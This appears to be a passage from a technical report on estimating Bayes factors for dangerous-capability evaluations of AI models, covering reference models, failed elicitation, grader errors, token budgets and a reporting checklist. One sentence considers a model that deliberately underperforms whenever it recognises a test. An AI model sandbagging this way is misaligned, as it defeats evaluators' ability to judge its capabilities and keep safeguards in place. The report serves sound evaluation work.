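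Weber and colleagues limit overstatement in a similar way. They add to their logistic regression a correction with the weight of one imaginary speaker.

The next table assumes perfect separation throughout, with different numbers of reference models.

| Capable models | Incapable models | High score favours H1 by | Low score favours H0 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.75 | 8 |
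| 0 | 10 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 501 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

When there are no capable reference models, as for CB-2, nobody has seen how a capable model scores. A low score can therefore never favour H0 by more than 2 to 1, however many incapable models the evaluator tests.

An evaluator can get a far larger Bayes factor by assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. If capable models average 80 points and incapable models 20, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 80 gives a Bayes factor of about 66 million. Nearly all of this number comes from the assumption, because twenty models are too few to show that the curves are accurate that far from their centres.

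Forensic scientists can get thousands of different-speaker comparisons from a few dozen speakers, but AI evaluators have no equivalent method. Running one reference model a thousand times shows how that model behaves but doesn't show how much models differ from each other.

### Choosing the reference population

The factor of 11 applies to a new model only if it resembles the reference models. Suppose that 90% of capable models score above the cut-off, as do 40% of models just below the threshold and 1% of models far below it. The Bayes factor for a high score then depends on the mix of incapable models:

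| Incapable models just below the threshold | Bayes factor for a high score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 50% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 2.25 |

Old, weak models are the easiest to classify as incapable, so a collection chosen for convenience will tend to exaggerate the evidence for H1. The evaluator should choose the mix that best represents what the new model could be if it lacks the capability. The equivalent step in a voice case is choosing the relevant population. Morrison and colleagues ask practitioners to state that population openly and to admit that judging whether the data represent it is subjective.

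The test conditions should also match. If evaluators gave the new model a larger budget or more attempts than the reference models, its high score might reflect those advantages. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) similarly argues that validation data should resemble the case as closely as possible. When suitable data do not exist, Morrison and colleagues recommend abandoning the comparison.

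### Related models

Many AI models share a base model, training data or a developer, so ten reference models may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Suppose the ten models on each side form two families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. Dividing ten by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the rough correction for similar prompts, leaves about 3.3 effective models on each side, and the Bayes factor for perfect separation falls from 11 to about 4.3. If each family counted as a single model, the factor would be 3.

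Relatedness can also make a validation look better than it is. When Morrison and colleagues test a same-speaker or different-speaker pair, they remove every comparison involving any speaker in that pair from the data used to fit the mapping. The equivalent for AI would be to leave out a whole model family at a time. If an evaluator left out only one version of a model, its near-copies would remain in the fitting data and could make the prediction look easier than it is.

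If all the capable models came from one developer and all the incapable ones from another, the score might reflect the developer instead of the capability. Age creates the same problem, because capable models are usually newer. Answer length or familiarity with the test format could then separate the two groups perfectly, even though a new model without the capability could share those features.

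### Knowing the truth about a reference model

A forensic scientist knows who is speaking on a test recording because it was made with a known speaker. No equally simple record shows whether an AI model can help a team build a new weapon, so evaluators have to label the model using other evidence, and any errors in the label carry over into the Bayes factor.

Random errors in the labels make the evidence look weaker. If a test separates the two groups perfectly but a tenth of the labels on each side are wrong, the apparent Bayes factor can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, even with unlimited reference models.

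Errors shared by the labels and the test are more serious. Suppose poor elicitation hides the ability of half of all capable models, both when experts label them and when evaluators test them. Those models get the label "incapable" and low scores, so the test seems to separate capable from incapable models perfectly. But half of all new capable models would also score low, so a low score would favour H0 by at most 2 to 1, even if the reference models seemed to support 11 to 1 or more. The same would happen if a developer had used the evaluation itself to decide which models were capable.

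Developers can build reference models whose abilities they control, for example by training relevant knowledge into one copy of a model but not another. This gives more reliable labels, but the copies are closely related and may not behave like models that gained or lacked the ability through ordinary training. Forensic scientists face a similar trade-off. Van Lierop and colleagues note that when casework data are scarce, researchers sometimes validate in two stages and use laboratory data for part of the work.

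The method is easiest to defend for a warning level that evaluators can measure directly but at high cost, for example by testing whether novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help. They could run this trial on a few dozen models from different families and use the results to calibrate a cheap automated test.

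## A simulated agent evaluation, worked by hand

An evaluator with too few reference models to estimate score frequencies by counting can simulate the evaluation instead. In this invented example, an AI agent must pass four stages of an attack on a practice network in order, and an attempt ends at the first stage the agent fails. A model with the capability (H1) passes each stage with probability 0.8, and a model without it (H0) passes each with probability 0.4. The evaluator runs five attempts, and none succeeds.

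### Five failed attempts

A full attempt succeeds with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 0.4096 under H1 and 0.4<sup>4</sup> = 0.0256 under H0. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.072 under H1 and 0.878 under H0, so the Bayes factor is

$$B=\left(\frac{1-0.4096}{1-0.0256}\right)^5=\left(\frac{0.5904}{0.9744}\right)^5\approx0.082$$

This favours H0 by 12 to 1. The developer in the earlier example needed a factor below 0.09 to leave safeguards off, and could now do so.

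But the calculation assumes that the testers always bring out what the model can do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole set-up, meaning the prompts, tools and supporting software, fails to elicit the capability. A capable model then passes each stage only 40% of the time, as under H0. All five attempts use the same set-up, so a failure of elicitation affects all of them:

$$P(\text{five failures}\mid H_1)=0.8\times0.072+0.2\times0.878\approx0.233$$

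Dividing by 0.878 gives a Bayes factor of 0.265, or only 3.8 to 1 in favour of H0. The developer would have to keep the safeguards on.

More attempts with the same set-up hardly help. After *n* failed attempts, the Bayes factor is

$$B_n=0.2+0.8\times\left(\frac{0.5904}{0.9744}\right)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not, so no number of attempts takes the evidence past 5 to 1. An evaluator who treated the 20% as a separate risk on each attempt would wrongly report 6.6 to 1 after five attempts, and could reach any figure by running more.

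The cap is 1 divided by the chance of a shared failure. If that chance is 5%, five failed attempts favour H0 by 7.8 to 1 and the cap is 20 to 1. If it is 50%, the same five failures favour H0 by 1.8 to 1 and the cap is 2 to 1.

### Other kinds of shared failure

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied hidden failures that affect every measurement at once. One of their examples is a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased one, a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior odds are even, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. After the first few witnesses, further agreement makes guilt less probable, because a long unanimous run is a sign of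 bias.

In the four-stage example, the evidence levels off instead of falling because a failed set-up makes a capable model behave like an incapable one. The evidence would fall if the 20% risk were instead a broken tool that stops every model, capable or not. In that case, the evidence for H0 peaks at about 4 to 1 after nine failed attempts and drops to 2.1 to 1 after fifty. By then, a broken tool is a likely explanation under both hypotheses, since even an incapable model should have succeeded about once.

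Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled missed capabilities in a more general way. In their model, tests never overstate how dangerous an AI system is, but they can understate it. Let *y*\* be the threshold, *y* the system's true level of danger, and *r*(*u*) the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. If *y* is above *y*\*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

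$$P(\text{miss})=\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y}r(u)\,du\right)$$

In this model, the tests never flag a system below the threshold, so when they find nothing, the Bayes factor equals the chance of missing a system above it. That chance is highest for systems just above the threshold, because the integral then covers only a short range. A single figure such as 20% is therefore an average over the capable systems the evaluator has in mind, and it is too low for those that only just qualify.

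### More attempts or more set-ups

A second set-up can raise the cap if it fails independently of the first. Five failed attempts in each of two independent set-ups give a Bayes factor of 0.265 × 0.265 = 0.070, or 14 to 1 in favour of H0, compared with only 4.9 to 1 for ten failed attempts in one set-up.

| How the evaluator divides ten failed attempts | Evidence for H0 |
|---|---|
| Ten in one set-up | 4.9 to 1 |
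| Five in each of two set-ups | 14 to 1 |
| Two in each of five set-ups | 34 to 1 |
| One in each of ten set-ups | 44 to 1 |

The last two rows are optimistic. Good set-ups take time to build, and ten hasty ones would probably each have more than a 20% chance of failing.

Set-ups also rarely fail independently. The same testers may overlook the same trick or use the same flawed tool every time. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test could do so in every set-up. Suppose that half of the 20% risk comes from causes that affect every set-up. Five failed attempts in each of two set-ups then favour H0 by 7.7 to 1 instead of 14 to 1, and adding more set-ups could never raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

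The same reasoning applies to the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average pass rate over *M* tasks with *N* attempts at each. If *ρ* is the true success rate on a task and *τ*² is the variance of *ρ* between tasks, it is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. If we count a whole network as one task, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy give *M* = 1 and *N* = 12. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

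### Recovering the factor by simulation

The four-stage example has a likelihood, so nobody needs a simulation to analyse it. Simulating it is still a useful check on the program, because the right answer is known. The simulator takes a few lines:

```
function simulate(H):
    elicited = (random() < 0.8)
    p = 0.8 if (H is H1 and elicited) else 0.4
    successes = 0
    repeat 5 times:
        if all four draws of random() are below p:
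            successes = successes + 1
    return successes
```

The program draws `elicited` once, before the loop, so a failure applies to every attempt. Moving that line inside the loop would give each attempt a separate risk of failure and produce the wrong answer of 6.6 to 1.

To apply ABC, the evaluator runs the simulator 10,000 times under each hypothesis and keeps the runs with no successes. On average, this keeps 2,331 runs from H1 and 8,784 from H0, and the ratio is 0.265. The result varies from one set of simulations to another. Its relative standard error is

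$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.233}{2{,}331}+\frac{1-0.878}{8{,}784}}\approx1.9\%$$

so about 95% of repetitions would give a factor between 0.256 and 0.275. This error concerns only the number of simulations. If the true chance of a failed set-up were 40%, the estimate would be just as precise and still be wrong.

The number of successes is also an incomplete summary. If an attempt fails after passing *k* stages, the ratio of its probabilities under H1 and H0 is 2<sup>*k*</sup>/3, because each stage passed contributes 0.8/0.4 and the failed stage contributes 0.2/0.6. For five failed attempts that pass *T* stages in total, the Bayes factor is

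$$B=0.2+0.8\times\frac{2^T}{3^5}$$

| Stages passed in five failed attempts | Bayes factor for H1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 13.7 |

Five failures can therefore favour H1 if the agent kept reaching the last stages. An evaluator who knows *T* should use it, which with ABC means matching simulations on *T* as well. For *T* = 8, about 82 runs from H1 and 79 from H0 would match, and the relative standard error would rise from 1.9% to about 16%.

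### What removes the likelihood

Real evaluations have features that the short program leaves out. Each is easy to add to a simulator, but together they can make the likelihood impossible to write down.

Testers adapt as they go, and often stop early:

```
while tester_continues(history): history.add(attempt(tester_revises(setup, history)))
```

Some stopping rules are explicit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. If the model received feedback, the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, it ended when another language model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent, or when the budget ran out. A rule that depends only on the recorded results does not change the Bayes factor for the full record, because once those results are known,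 the decision to stop is equally probable under H1 and H0.

The difficulty comes from decisions based on details that testers do not report. Suppose a tester stops after one attempt if the agent fails at the first stage, and otherwise makes four more. The report "no successes in one attempt" then means the agent failed at the first stage, which favours H0 by 2.1 to 1. If the tester had always planned a single attempt, the same report would favour H0 by only 1.5 to 1. No one could write a formula for when a human tester will stop because the transcripts look hopeless, but a simulator can imitate that decision using a rule fitted to past testers' decisions.

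Token budgets cut attempts short. A token is a small piece of text, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can read and write during an attempt:

```
tokens = tokens + draw_tokens(stage, ability); if tokens > budget: return failed
```

If, under both hypotheses, the budget cuts off half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, five failures favour H0 by 2.1 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1. The exact effect depends on how many tokens the agent spent at each stage and how often it retried.

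Automatic graders make mistakes, both when they follow fixed rules and when they are language models:

```
recorded_pass = (random() < (sensitivity if solved else 1 - specificity))
```

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. If *θ* is the true success rate, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected recorded rate as

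$$p=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,\theta+(1-\text{specificity})$$

One of their example graders has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. In the four-stage evaluation, it would record a success in 32% of an incapable model's attempts, although the model truly succeeds in only 2.6%. One recorded success in one attempt would then favour H1 by 1.6 to 1, compared with 13 to 1 for a perfect grader. Five recorded failures would be affected much less, giving odds of 3.3 to 1 against H1 instead of 3.8 to 1. False passes therefore matter most when the evaluator wants to claim that a model is dangerous.

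Finally, testers may try many set-ups and report only the best one:

```
return max(score(setup) for setup in setups_tried)
```

Suppose a report states that the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts. If the testers tried one set-up, the result favours H1 by 6.3 to 1. If they tried ten independent set-ups with five attempts each and reported only the best, an incapable model would produce such a report 73% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. Reporting the best set-up is reasonable if the aim is to find the most a model can do, but readers cannot calculate how surprising the result is unless they know how many set-ups the testers tried.

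Each feature has a formula in simple cases, as the grader's does, but the formula becomes unmanageable when the features interact. A false pass from the grader may lead the testers to stop before trying the next set-up, and the final report may give only the best score. The likelihood would then have to sum over every set-up the testers might have tried, every point at which they might have stopped, and every mistake the grader might have made.

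### Measuring the difficulty of each stage

A simulator is only as good as its inputs, and evaluators can measure some of them from published or existing data. For stage difficulty, a common tool is the Rasch model, which places tasks and AI models on one scale. If *θ* now stands for a model's ability and *b* for a task's difficulty, then

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

In the four-stage example, the capable model's ability is 1.8 units above the incapable model's. If the last stage were one unit harder than the others, the capable model's chance of passing it would fall to 60% and the incapable model's to 20%. Five failures would then favour H0 by 3.0 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1, because a capable model would be more likely to fail.

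*CWE-bench* (2026) fits this model to 250 security tasks that each agent attempted four times. The predicted chance of success on the task of median difficulty was 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. The strongest agent would fail more often than not on 66 tasks, with a 95% interval from 48 to 78. The width of that interval is a concern for dangerous-capability evaluations because they depend on the hardest tasks.

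Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, calibrate difficulty more precisely. They ran nine reference models 40 times on each item and kept only items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. Items with a pass rate near 50% reveal the most about a model's ability, because almost any model of similar ability passes an easy item and fails a hard one. Their items tested refusals, instruction-following and resistance to flattery, so evaluators would need to repeat this calibration for attacks on networks.

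*Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks that have no results yet from features of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. However, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a fitted difficulty may also reflect how strict the scoring is or how familiar the task is, and that a fitted ability may reflect the agent's supporting software. A simulator that used a fitted ability and then added a separate allowance for poor supporting software could count the same problem twice.

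Evaluators can also start the agent at each stage and measure the four success rates separately. Multiplying them may give the wrong success rate for full attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research that found estimates from separate milestones understated how often agents completed the whole task. In the four-stage example, understating the capable model's success rate would make the evidence from five failures look weaker than it is.

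### Measuring budgets and graders

AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, though with large variation. About 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed its 32-step corporate network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator could use these data to set the distribution for `draw_tokens`, then check that distribution against the tokens agents used at each stage.

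The effect of a larger budget depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, average performance rose by 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The evaluator therefore needs measurements from tasks like those in the evaluation. The measurements also need to come from recent models, which often gain more from extra tokens.

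Evaluators can measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people check a sample of its decisions. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that accepts 30% of responses, people must check about 200 responses to get the 95% interval for the true success rate below 10 percentage points wide, even with unlimited test results. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses sensitivity and specificity to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that the grader records.

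Rule-based graders need checking too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites one that was right only 67% of the time on the easier part of a benchmark, mainly because it rejected correct answers written in a different form. Human checkers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that an evaluator who treats human labels as the truth measures only how often the grader agrees with them. The evaluator can correct for this if the human error rates are known and the humans' errors are independent of the grader's.

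A grader can rank models fairly well while giving the wrong scores. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model grader with three experts in a chemical and biological evaluation. The grader mostly preserved the experts' ranking, but its scores were 23.8 points higher for resistance to misuse and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness, on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues use the grader only to rank models. The same threshold would mean something different on the grader's scores than on the experts'.

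Some errors also affect many attempts at once. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that language models tend to favour longer answers and answers from related models. It proposes a statistical model that estimates the graders' biases and the tested models' performance together. The simulator should draw such a bias once per model and apply it to every attempt, as it does with `elicited`, instead of drawing a new error each time.

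### Measuring the chance of a failed set-up

The 20% chance of failed elicitation has the most influence on the result and is the hardest input to measure. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites findings that better elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that, on some agent tasks, METR found much larger differences between elicitation methods than between versions of a model. Neither finding measures how often a competent team misses a capability completely.

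An evaluator could estimate the chance that a set-up misses a real capability by giving testers a reference model known to be capable, without telling them so, and counting the set-ups that fail to reveal it. In its protocol, AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, and such records would supply the counts. If ten independent set-ups all succeed, the chance that the next one fails is 1/12 by Laplace's rule. Five failed attempts by a new model would then favour H0 by 6.3 to 1, and the cap would be 12 to 1.

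This estimate may be too low for a new model, because testers may have had years to learn how to get the most from an older reference model but only a few days with the new one. If so, the evidence for H0 is weaker than it looks.

### A procedure

An evaluator who wants to use simulation for a capability claim could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down H1 and H0 as ranges of success rates, with a prior for each, and decide what the report will contain.
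2. Measure the simulator's inputs on other models and tasks. Write the testers' stopping rule, the token budget, the grader's errors and the reporting rule into the program.
3. Switch off the complicated features and check that the program reproduces an exact answer, such as 0.265 in the four-stage example.
4. Switch them on again, choose the summaries for ABC or train a network, and test the method's calibration on fresh simulations.
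5. Develop the set-ups on separate tasks. Then run the final attempts, divided among set-ups that are as different as possible.
6. Check whether the real result resembles the simulated ones, and stop if it does not.
7. Calculate the Bayes factor, then recalculate it with other plausible inputs and priors.

The fifth step follows *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. *Best Practice* calls tuning a set-up on the same data as the final test one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. It does not formally cover agents, but states that its practices also apply to many agent evaluations.

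### What to report

The Network also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, keep full logs, and check automatic graders against human judgments. A Bayes factor from a simulator needs these records and several more. The report should contain:

- the exact wording of H1 and H0, the success rates that each allows, and the priors;
- every set-up the testers tried, with the number of attempts, the results, and the reason they stopped;
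- the model version, tools, safeguards and token budget, and how many attempts ran out of tokens;
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human-checked decisions behind them;
- the assumed chance of a shared failure, the evidence for it, and the resulting cap on the Bayes factor;
- the summary statistics or network inputs that the factor uses, and any recorded results that it leaves out;
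- the simulator's code, the number of simulations, the sampling error, and the largest factor that the calibration tests could check;
- the comparison between the real result and the simulated ones;
- the Bayes factor, with its range under the other inputs and priors.

For the four-stage example, the last entry might read: "3.8 to 1 in favour of H0, or between 1.8 and 7.8 to 1 if the chance of a failed set-up is between 50% and 5%."
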